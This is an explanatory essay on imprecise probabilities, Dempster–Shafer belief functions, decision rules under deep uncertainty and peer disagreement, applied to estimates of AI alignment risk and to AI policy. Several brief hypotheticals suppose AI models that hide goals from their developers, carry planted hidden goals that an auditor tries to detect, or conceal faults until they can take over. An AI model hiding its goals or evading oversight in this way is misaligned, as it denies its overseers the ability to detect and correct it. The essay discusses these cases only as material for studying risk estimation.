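The best-known argument against ranges is in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010). Elga thinks a perfectly rational person could not have a range of credences. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to have a credence of exactly 54% that toothpaste will come out next, and natural to say something like "between 10% and 80%". His argument against such ranges uses two bets on a claim, H, offered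 one straight after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth taking if the credence in H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 60% |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 40% |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | Anything, compared with refusing both |

The person knows about both offers in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about H between them. Anyone with a single credence will take at least one bet, because bet A is favorable below 60%, bet B is favorable above 40%, and every number meets at least one of those conditions. For someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80%, bet A's expected value ranges from a $12.50 gain to a $5 loss, and bet B's from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. Neither bet is clearly good or bad, so they seem free to refuse each one. If they refuse both, they give up the certain $5 they would have made by taking both.

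Elga then considers ways to avoid this result. The person could bet as if their credence were 45%, the middle of the range. But then a ticket paying $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to them, which is the precision they wanted to avoid. They could instead treat refusing A as raising their credence to at least 60%, so that they must accept B. But refusing a bet is not evidence about H. Under this rule, someone unsure whether it will rain would have to become confident that it won't just because they put on a suede jacket. Or they could refuse A and plan to accept B. But when B is offered, its payoffs are the same as if A had never been offered, so a person who cares only about money has no extra reason to take it.

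Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that a rule for choosing with ranges can rule out refusing both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a cautious rule of comparing options by their lowest expected value in the range. Someone who follows it and looks ahead will take both bets. They can see that if they accept A, they will also accept B, turning a possible loss into a certain $5, and that if they refuse A, they will refuse B too and get nothing. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The encyclopedia article adds that even if no good rule for choosing existed, this would be a problem for the theory of choice and not necessarily for ranges as a description of belief.

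Elga's bets are still a useful warning for AI policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gives "alignment is hard" a range of 10% to 80%. A fund for safety research would gain $15 billion if alignment is hard and lose $10 billion if it isn't. A fund for adopting AI faster would lose $10 billion if alignment is hard and gain $15 billion if it isn't. A government that rejected each proposal because the evidence was too uncertain would miss the guaranteed $5 billion gain from funding both. It could avoid this by considering the two together.

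The argument also has some influence among people who set charitable priorities. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 forum post about Elga's paper, uses the argument against the claim that people know too little about the future to have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another.

Even if Elga is right, rational people need not all assign the same probability. He says that the same evidence might permit several credences, as long as each one is precise. One person could put the chance of alignment failure at 15% and another at 40% without either making a mistake.

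### The case for a range

If a coin has landed heads in half of 100 tosses, one's credence that the next toss will land heads should be about 50%. For an untossed coin that might be bent either way, 50% seems right too, since nothing favours one side. The two credences are equal, but the first is based on much more evidence. Philosophers distinguish the weight of evidence, which is how much there is, from its balance, which is the direction it points. A person who uses ranges can show the difference in weight by giving the tested coin 50% and the untossed coin a range of 0% to 100%.

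Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce all argued that a person's credence should reflect the weight of the evidence in this way. Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Levi held that a person who declines to give a number may have thought clearly about the evidence and judged that any exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes three tennis matches used as examples by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the first, a spectator knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, the spectator has never heard of either player. In the third, the spectator knows that one player is far better but not which one. With a single credence, the spectator would give each player a 50% chance of winning in all three matches, although a 90%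 chance for a given player is almost certainly wrong in the first match and might be about right in the third.

People who prefer single numbers reply that the difference shows in how far new evidence would move the number. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin, but to 67% for the untested one. On this view, someone who says 15% for alignment failure should also say how far a given result would move them. If one person would go to 60% on learning that a model had hidden its goals from its developers, and another would go to 17%, their estimates of 15% mean different things. This is a good answer to the complaint that a single number can't express weight, but it doesn't justify the choices most people made with Ellsberg's urns, because the odds on the next draw are still even.

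Levi also thought ranges suited groups whose members disagree, and individuals torn between views. Averaging the members' probabilities can lose something they all agree on. Suppose one adviser gives each of two safeguards a one-third chance of failing, another gives each a two-thirds chance, and both think the failures are independent. Averaging their probabilities gives each safeguard a 50% chance of failing, but gives both about a 28% chance of failing together, when independence requires 25%. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the failures are linked, which neither adviser believes. Keeping both advisers' probabilities as a set avoids this.

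### Ranges that widen, and ranges that never narrow

Learning something new can make a range of probabilities wider, which philosophers call dilation. In an example by Roger White, someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. They then paint over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. Suppose the coin lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads only if the statement is true, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the statement, which runs from 0% to 100%. Your credence in heads would have widened in the same way if the denial had come up.

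A test for misaligned AI could have this effect. Imagine that researchers have planted a hidden goal in half of a set of models, and that an auditor has a new tool that flags suspicious ones. The tool is right somewhere between 10% and 90% of the time, and the auditor has no idea where in that range. Before the test, the auditor's credence that a particular model has a hidden goal is 50%. Whether or not the tool flags the model, that credence widens to a range of 10% to 90%. It seems odd that either result should leave the auditor more uncertain, and odder that the auditor might prefer not to run the test.

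Defenders of ranges reply by treating the range as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. A member who thinks the tool is 90% accurate goes up to 90% after a flag and down to 10% without one. A member who thinks it is 10% accurate does the opposite. Both update correctly and end up at opposite ends of the range, even though the range looks the same with or without a flag. An auditor who averaged over the possible accuracies would probably stay at 50% and ignore the tool. The wide range at least shows that the next step is to find out how accurate the tool is.

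The opposite problem is belief inertia, in which a range never narrows. If someone's credence covers everything from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence can change it, because updating multiplies the odds, which leaves 0% at 0% and 100% at 100%. Evidence can change a range that excludes those two endpoints. The table starts with a range of 1% to 90% for the probability that alignment is hard, and adds independent results, each three times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other.

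| Number of results | All favour "hard" | All favour "easy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% to 90% | 1% to 90% |
| 1 | 3% to 96% | 0.3% to 75% |
| 2 | 8% to 99% | 0.1% to 50% |
| 4 | 45% to 99.9% | 0.01% to 10% |

The first result in favour of "hard" widens the range slightly, and it takes several more to narrow it much. The table also assumes that everyone agrees on what each result means. If the pessimists on the committee think a result is three times as likely when alignment is hard, and the optimists think it is three times as likely when alignment is easy, one such result widens the range to between 0.3% and 96%, and later ones widen it further. This is close to what happens in practice, because optimists and pessimists often interpret the same test differently.

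Walley accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance learns nothing from evidence, and recommended starting from ranges that fall a little short of it. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that this problem is quite general, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise credences. Other theorists would drop committee members whose views made the observed evidence extremely improbable. That would do little to settle the dispute over alignment, because nothing so far has surprised people who expect trouble only from systems able to take over.

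### What range the evidence on alignment allows

People who give a single figure for AI risk mostly defend it as shorthand that others can check. Carlsmith published 5% even though his estimate varied with his mood. He had split it into steps, so reviewers could say exactly where they disagreed. Hickman defended numbers on similar grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures, and Anthropic gave no probabilities for its three scenarios. Both positions fit what policy analysts call deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

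It is easier to hold a forecaster to a single probability than to a range. Under the Brier score, forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting their actual credence. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem to show that no scoring rule can reward honesty in this way for imprecise credences, such as ranges. This advantage of single probabilities matters for questions about the next few years, but much less for an existential catastrophe, because nobody will be able to score forecasts of one in time for the result to be useful.

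Ranges are also easy to misread, because people use them for different things. Carlsmith's drifting figure may mean that he has a single credence but can't tell exactly what it is. Levi had in mind someone who knows their own mind but finds that the evidence doesn't support one number. Someone who thinks 1% and 90% are equally likely to be right has a credence of 45.5%. A range is an imprecise credence only if the person declines to weight the figures inside it. Anyone who says "between 1% and 90%, but probably near the bottom" has begun to weight them, so it is fair to ask them for the weighted average.

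In principle the range should include every probability that the evidence leaves open, but there is no agreed way to find its ends. Using the lowest and highest answers lets the most extreme people set the range. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, one sceptical philosopher would set the bottom of the range for alignment difficulty and one anonymous engineer the top. Dropping the most extreme answers doesn't always help, because in the survey by Grace and colleagues even the middle 90% of answers included 0%, a probability that no evidence can raise. Leaving out people whose reasoning seems poor would help, but then people would argue about whose reasoning is poor.

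Giving a range exact ends also brings back the false precision that ranges were supposed to avoid. If the evidence can't justify 15% over 16%, it is hard to see how it could justify a lower end of 1% over 0.5%. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has suggested that the ends should be vague too. Vague ends probably represent the evidence more honestly, but they are harder to calculate with.

Some ranges do have a firm basis. If two safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing, and nobody knows whether the same fault could defeat both, the chance that both fail is somewhere between 0% and 30%. Reporting 9%, the product of the two, assumes that the failures are independent. A developer who doesn't know whether they are should report the range or find out.

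A range of 1% to 90% is useful for some decisions and not others. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if alignment is hard is worth its cost at any probability above 0.5%, so anyone whose estimate falls in the range should support it. The range doesn't settle whether to adopt the earlier measure, which is worth its cost only above 10%. A single estimate of 15% favors adopting it, but if the person who made the estimate could as easily have said 8%, that answer is close to arbitrary.

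A wide range can also conceal agreement. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel both thought that faster AI progress raises the risk. Suppose their estimates ran from 1% to 60% for slow progress and from 2% to 90% for rapid progress, with every forecaster giving rapid progress the higher number. The two ranges overlap so much that a reader who saw only the ranges might conclude that nobody knows which is more dangerous. Publishing each person's pair of estimates would show the agreement. Keynes thought people could often make this kind of comparison without being able to measure either probability.

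## Measuring ignorance and deciding without one number

A range such as 1% to 90% shows that someone is unsure, but not whether they have seen strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, proposes a way to tell these cases apart. Policymakers would still ask experts how probable an AI catastrophe is, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

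### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn's method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, where "belief" in a claim means the strength of the evidence for it. The claim's plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance is the difference between plausibility and belief.

CSET's example is a die with three of its six sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, for the one visible star, and plausibility is 4/6, because two sides are known to be blank. The gap of 3/6 comes from the hidden sides. Lohn writes this as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], of support for a claim, support against it, and ignorance, which always add up to 1. To turn a triplet into a probability, he divides the support for the claim by the sum of the support for and against it. For the die this gives 1/3, the share of visible sides with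 a star.

Ordinary probability can produce precise figures from no knowledge at all. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert gives the first component a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about the other two. The usual approach splits the remaining 70% equally between them, 35% each. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the expert can assign the 70% to the pair without dividing it.

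A single probability can likewise stand for very different states of knowledge. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 25% might hold the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], meaning that they know all they need to and consider catastrophe fairly implausible. They might instead hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], meaning that they have almost no evidence and that catastrophe is 99.7% plausible. Lohn suspects that some experts have 25% support for catastrophe, no evidence against it and a great deal of ignorance, and use the word "probability" for what he calls belief.

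He applies this to the sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, whose median estimates began at 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had exactly the same evidence for catastrophe:

| | Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Support against catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
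| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

If these triplets were right, the groups would agree on the case for catastrophe. The 250-fold gap would come only from their disagreement about the case against it and about how much remains unknown, so they would need to discuss those rather than better evidence that AI is dangerous.

Lohn says only that this is mathematically possible. The participants' beliefs seem to have differed too, because the concerned group cited the species that died out after humans arrived, which is support for catastrophe. If the concerned group's triplet were right, they would also have based their figure of 25% on 0.2% of the evidence they needed, and probably few of them would describe themselves that way.

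The gap also depends on how one converts triplets into probabilities. Lohn's formula in effect divides ignorance in the same proportion as the known evidence. One could just as well divide it equally, as if each hidden side of the die had a 50% chance of having a star. The same two triplets would then give probabilities of about 25% and 50%, a twofold gap.

### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn illustrates conflicting evidence with two witnesses to a murder that only one person committed. The first witness, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and the second, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness provides no information, so the first testimony gives 80% belief that Mustard is guilty but no belief that he is innocent.

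Multiplying the figures gives a 60% chance that both witnesses are reliable, which is impossible because they accuse different people. This 60% is called the conflict. The other combinations leave 20% against Mustard, 15% against Plum and 5% ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Yager's rule keeps the 20% and 15% and adds the conflict to ignorance, raising it to 65%.

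Suppose two experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remainder of each expert's 100% counts as evidence against catastrophe, their agreed support is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% against it. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule divides the 3% by the 71% on which they agree and gives 4.2%. Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The table shows how much the result depends on the analyst's other choices.

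| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| They are evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| They are evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
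| As above, and both experts judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into a 4.2% chance of catastrophe because it treats even odds as the neutral starting point, so each estimate counts as independent evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the right combination would be 81%. Most experts on AI risk have read much the same arguments, so treating their estimates as independent is a mistake whether it lowers or raises the combined figure, and pooling them is better.

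### Objections to the method

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that belief in this sense is a poor guide to action. In his example, Mary has made either a ham sandwich or a turkey one. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter guesses correctly. Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But while he doesn't know the filling, neither result of the toss would prove that he has won, so his belief in winning is zero. If Mary tells him the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whichever filling she names.

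Pearl concluded that a belief function measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit needs the second probability, because the decision depends on how likely a part is to be faulty. Someone who acted on belief functions could pay for information that makes no difference to their decision. For example, a government that planned to restrict AI once its belief in catastrophe passed 10% might commission a study that would raise it above 10% whatever the study found. A coherent probability would already be above 10%, because it equals the average of the values it could take after the study.

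The method can also hide ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with a one in three chance, and a jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the third is guilty, the jailer could only have named the second. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, with no gap between belief and plausibility.

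Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, examined Dempster's rule for combining evidence, and a paradox about the rule is named after him. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* gives the figures. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The two agree only on the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and assigns the tumour 100% belief.

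The absurd result comes from treating both doctors as infallible when each has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If the analyst treats each as 90% reliable, belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get 47% each. Expert estimates of AI risk need the same allowance for unreliability before they are combined. Surveyed AI researchers gave answers from 0% to 100%, and Dempster's rule cannot combine those two extremes because they conflict totally, which would mean dividing by zero.

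*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a published reply to Pearl, accepted that his argument is correct under its assumptions but questioned whether those assumptions are always necessary. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* still called for extensive studies before anyone could apply the method safely. However, Pearl thought belief functions offer a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people summarise what they have observed.

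Lohn quotes this concession and makes several of his own. He accepts that the rules can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that none is always best. He also accepts that experts have had less practice at judging the strength of evidence than at giving probabilities, and that both tasks are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". He defends the method mainly as a way to describe and communicate risk, which is the use it suits best. Asking experts for a triplet would show what kind of disagreement they have, but a government choosing a policy would still need a rule for turning the answers into a decision.

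### When a range is enough to act on

The standard rule is to compare options by their expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. By this rule, a precaution that costs *c* and would avert a loss *L* is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than *c*/*L*. Suppose the loss is $100 billion and its probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. A $50 million precaution is then worth taking, because its threshold is 0.05%. A $5 billion precaution may or may not be, because its threshold of 5% falls within the range.

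This assumes that the precautions always work. If each has a one in ten chance of working, the thresholds rise to 0.5% and 50%. The range then rules out the more expensive precaution but doesn't settle whether to take the cheaper one. For AI, the chance that a policy would work is as uncertain as the risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil, pointed out that there is no clear baseline to compare a policy with. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they ask, so nobody can say what the risk would be if nobody tried to reduce it.

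The size of the loss matters too. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which makes *L* so large that almost any probability justifies almost any measure to prevent it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. They add that even for a catastrophe short of extinction, a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Another reader replied that taking small probabilities seriously is often right, since nobody would want a critical nuclear power plant part with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. But engineers can test such a part, whereas no test will reveal that an estimate of AI risk is a hundred times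 too high, and the calculation will then justify spending up to a hundred times too much.

### Rules that do not need one probability

Worst-case rules avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities or using only the ends of a range. The table below uses invented losses, in billions of dollars, and includes the cost of each policy.

| Policy | Loss if alignment is easy | Loss if it is hard | Expected loss if "hard" has a 0.1% chance | Expected loss if "hard" has a 20% chance |
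|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Moderate precaution | 5 | 45 | 5 | 13 |
| Heavy precaution | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The simplest worst-case rule, maximin, selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. That policy is heavy precaution, even if the chance of "hard" is one in a billion. A second rule minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances. The largest regret is 70 for no precaution, 15 for the moderate policy and 30 for the heavy one, so this rule selects the moderate policy. A third rule minimizes the highest expected loss within the range and also selects the moderate policy, at 13. All three can depend heavily on one extreme scenario, which for AI may be the least credible part of the evidence.

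Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, developed a different approach to long-range planning, called robust decision making. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, they ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests instead of what the future will bring. Analysts use computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, then look for strategies that do reasonably well in most of them instead of the best strategy for one forecast. They favour strategies that change as new information arrives. People also work back and forth with the computer, proposing a strategy and then searching for scenarios in which it fails.

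*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare a carbon tax with a mixture of taxes and technology subsidies, across 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the climate and the economy. They mapped which probabilities would favour each policy instead of giving a single forecast, and found that the mixture was better if severe climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Analysts could do the same for AI policy, and experts who disagree about the risk might still accept the results.

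Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the decision rule that often accompanies the method. It means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of cases. If the government in the table wants an expected loss of no more than $15 billion, the moderate policy meets that limit at every probability in the range. Taking no precaution exceeds it when the probability is above 15%, and heavy precaution always exceeds it.

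The rule is harder to apply when no option passes everywhere, because someone must then measure how much of the range each option covers, and the choice of measure can decide the result. In the table, no precaution has the lowest expected loss when the chance of "hard" is below 8.3%, and the moderate policy has the lowest from there to 20%. The moderate policy is therefore best over 59% of the range measured in percentage points, but no precaution is best over 83% of it measured in powers of ten, which is how people often think about small risks. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure is really a probability. Defenders can reply that no figure in the range is the true one, so the weight given to a figure isn't the probability that it is true. But the method's supporters often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that there is a true one.

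Mogensen and Thorstad defend settling for a good enough option, rather than choosing the one that is best over most of the range, by treating each probability in the range as a voter. Choosing the option that is best most often resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates split the vote. Measured in percentage points, the moderate policy is best over 59% of the range and no precaution is best over 41%. If officials drafted two slightly different versions of the moderate policy, each might be best over about 29% of the range, and no precaution would win. Robust satisficing resembles an election in which each voter approves every acceptable option, so similar policies don't take votes from one another.

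They therefore prefer a fixed standard for "acceptable". The RAND researchers usually define it by regret, which changes when someone adds an option. A fixed standard also fits catastrophes better. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it by then and there was therefore no regret in the technical sense.

For alignment, the weak point of robust decision making is its reliance on adapting. A government might adopt cheap precautions now and plan to add expensive ones when a warning sign appears. This works well if misaligned systems show their faults early. If trouble appears only in systems able to take over, the sign may never come, so planners have to include that scenario from the start and take some precautions without waiting for evidence. There is also no track record showing that the method works over such long periods.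 Mogensen and Thorstad note that if people had good evidence of what works over the long run, they wouldn't be so uncertain.

### What unreliable numbers can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to unjustified numbers when a rule would burden people heavily and unevenly. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would require companies and users to give up real benefits because of a speculative risk. Policymakers may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

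They still want governments to act, but favour policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Even the $50 million precaution above, which is worth its cost at any risk estimate between 0.1% and 20%, fails this test unless it also has some other benefit. Better security at AI companies, for example, would also prevent ordinary theft.

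Several readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had even suggested that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Another imagined learning from a reliable source only that aliens would arrive in 20 years. No past cases or theory would give a probability of disaster, but few people would conclude that they could ignore the news.

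The alien example shows that missing numbers are no reason for complacency, but it doesn't show how much to spend. Another reader pointed out that restricting or stopping AI may also have enormous costs. High plausibility doesn't settle how much to spend either. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large" figures might prompt more aggressive policy, but plausibility is high whenever evidence against a claim is scarce. The claim that restricting AI would cause a disaster could be highly plausible for the same reason, and a government can't act on both claims.

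The remaining dispute is about defaults. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and their critics put it on those who want to build something that might be dangerous. In the earlier example, the first default means rejecting a $5 billion precaution until someone shows that the risk is above 5%, and the second means adopting it until someone shows that the risk is below 5%. Not knowing the risk isn't a reason to prefer either default. The case for precaution is stronger when a mistake would be permanent, and weaker when the restriction would be hard to lift.

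### Thresholds without probabilities

Regulators and companies mostly avoid the problem by acting on things they can observe. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires developers to estimate the probability that a model is misaligned. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which it defines by figures such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

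Companies' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for what a model can do and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, and METR disagreed with the company over it.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice implies a judgment about the risk even if nobody writes it down. A low threshold makes sense when it triggers only light duties, such as testing and reporting, because those are worthwhile even if the risk is very small. A threshold that stops development is much harder to defend, and people who put the risk at 0.1% will want it in a different place from people who put the risk at 20%. Capability thresholds also apply equally to well-aligned and badly aligned models. That is a sensible precaution while nobody can reliably tell the two apart, but it means progress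 on alignment would not by itself relax the rules.

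## Reasonable disagreement or evidence that cannot settle the matter

Field notes that Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, while Yann LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero. A gap like this could last because some people reason badly, or because the evidence is thin enough that careful people can assign different probabilities. The evidence could also be equally likely under the rival views, and so give nobody a reason to change their mind. People would react differently to debate and new data depending on which explanation is right.

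| Cause of the gap | What debate should do | What new data should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | Narrow the gap as people find one another's mistakes | Show up the bad reasoners, whose other forecasts should also do worse |
| Evidence that permits several credences | Leave a gap, though each side may find the other reasonable | Narrow the gap, since both sides move the same way |
| Evidence that fits every view | Leave the gap as it was | Change little until someone finds a new kind of evidence |

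Bad reasoning probably explains part of the spread in estimates. Carlsmith, for example, found a contradiction in his own. But bad reasoning is unlikely to explain all of the spread, because the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned experts barely changed their estimates in eight weeks of debate, and in its 2022 tournament the most accurate forecasters estimated the risk no differently from the rest.

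### Why ideal reasoners would agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same credences and update them correctly can't still disagree once their current credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

His example is a coin that might be biased in either direction. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and, by Laplace's rule, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses also give 2/3. But if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they end up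 with the same probability.

AI experts announce their estimates and still disagree. They must therefore have started from different credences, reason imperfectly, or doubt one another's competence or honesty. The economist John Harsanyi held that people with the same information cannot rationally have different credences. Aumann thought lasting disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against this view, though not conclusive, since each might suspect the other of a systematic bias. He also thought that procedures for reaching agreement, such as the Delphi technique, make sense when people have different information, but not when they started from different credences. The AI experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still disagreed after three rounds of the Delphi technique, as one would expect if they had started from different credences.

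Suppose one person puts the chance of alignment failure at 1% and another at 50%, each based on independent evidence. If they began from the same credence, that credence determines what probability they should both reach after pooling their evidence.

| Credence both began with | Evidence behind the 1% | Evidence behind the 50% | Credence after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 99 to 1 for failure | 50% |
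| 10% | 11 to 1 against failure | 9 to 1 for failure | 8% |
| 50% | 99 to 1 against failure | None | 1% |

People who started with different credences can't use the table. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the assumption of identical starting credences problematic and note that people often still disagree after sharing all the facts that are easy to share.

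### Treating the other person as an equal

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. Elga and David Christensen argue that peers should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own, a view known as conciliationism. In Christensen's example, a group of friends is splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

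If the people at 1% and 50% are peers who have seen the same evidence, they should average their estimates, but there is more than one way to do that. Averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1, gives odds of about 1 to 10, or 9%. If a precaution is worthwhile only above 10%, they should adopt it under the first method but not the second.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that conciliationism ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one person says 20% while a peer misreads it and says 80%. A conciliationist would have both move to 50%, though only one of them made a mistake. Two people who misread evidence for 30% as supporting 70% and 90% would both move to 80% and count as reasonable. Kelly thinks people should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a peer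 disagrees, so that whoever read the evidence correctly moves less. Defenders of the steadfast view go further and say a person can reasonably keep their original estimate, which Kelly is inclined to accept in some cases.

Kelly seems right that a group of people can agree on a credence that their evidence doesn't support. But his advice is hard to apply to AI alignment, because someone who misread the evidence feels just as sure as someone who read it correctly.

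It is also hard to know who is a peer. Two students who have done years of homework together can count how often each was right when they disagreed. Nobody has such a record for predicting whether a system able to take over would be aligned. The encyclopedia entry suggests that this may make little difference, because being unable to tell who is more reliable is like being unable to tell which of two people is heavier. They seldom weigh exactly the same, but you will usually make the same decisions as if they did. Conciliationists also say that a person may discount a peer's opinion only for reasons independent of the disagreement. A sceptic may discount a worried researcher's opinion because the researcher's grant depends on the danger being serious, but not on the grounds that anyone who says 50% must be confused.

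Some defenders of the steadfast view appeal to private evidence. An engineer who has trained models for years may have a feel for them that she can't convey by argument. The philosopher Richard Feldman answers that the other person probably has private evidence too.

Even if people may reasonably keep their own credences, acting alone on them can be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues modelled a group in which any member can launch a harmful project, and each member estimates its value with some random error. If the typical error is as large as the harm, a group of four has about an even chance that somebody launches it. Likewise, if several companies could each build a dangerous system, the most optimistic company may decide for everyone.

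### Whether the evidence can permit several credences

The philosopher Roger White defends the uniqueness thesis, the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a claim. If he is right, at least one of the people who say 1% and 50% has made a mistake. Permissivists think the same evidence can sometimes support more than one credence.

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends permissivism with the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. They have read much the same books and papers, and it seems unlikely that everyone on the losing side is irrational. The uniqueness thesis also implies that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. If that number were 28, holding this belief after seeing 27 would be a mistake, and it is hard to see why.

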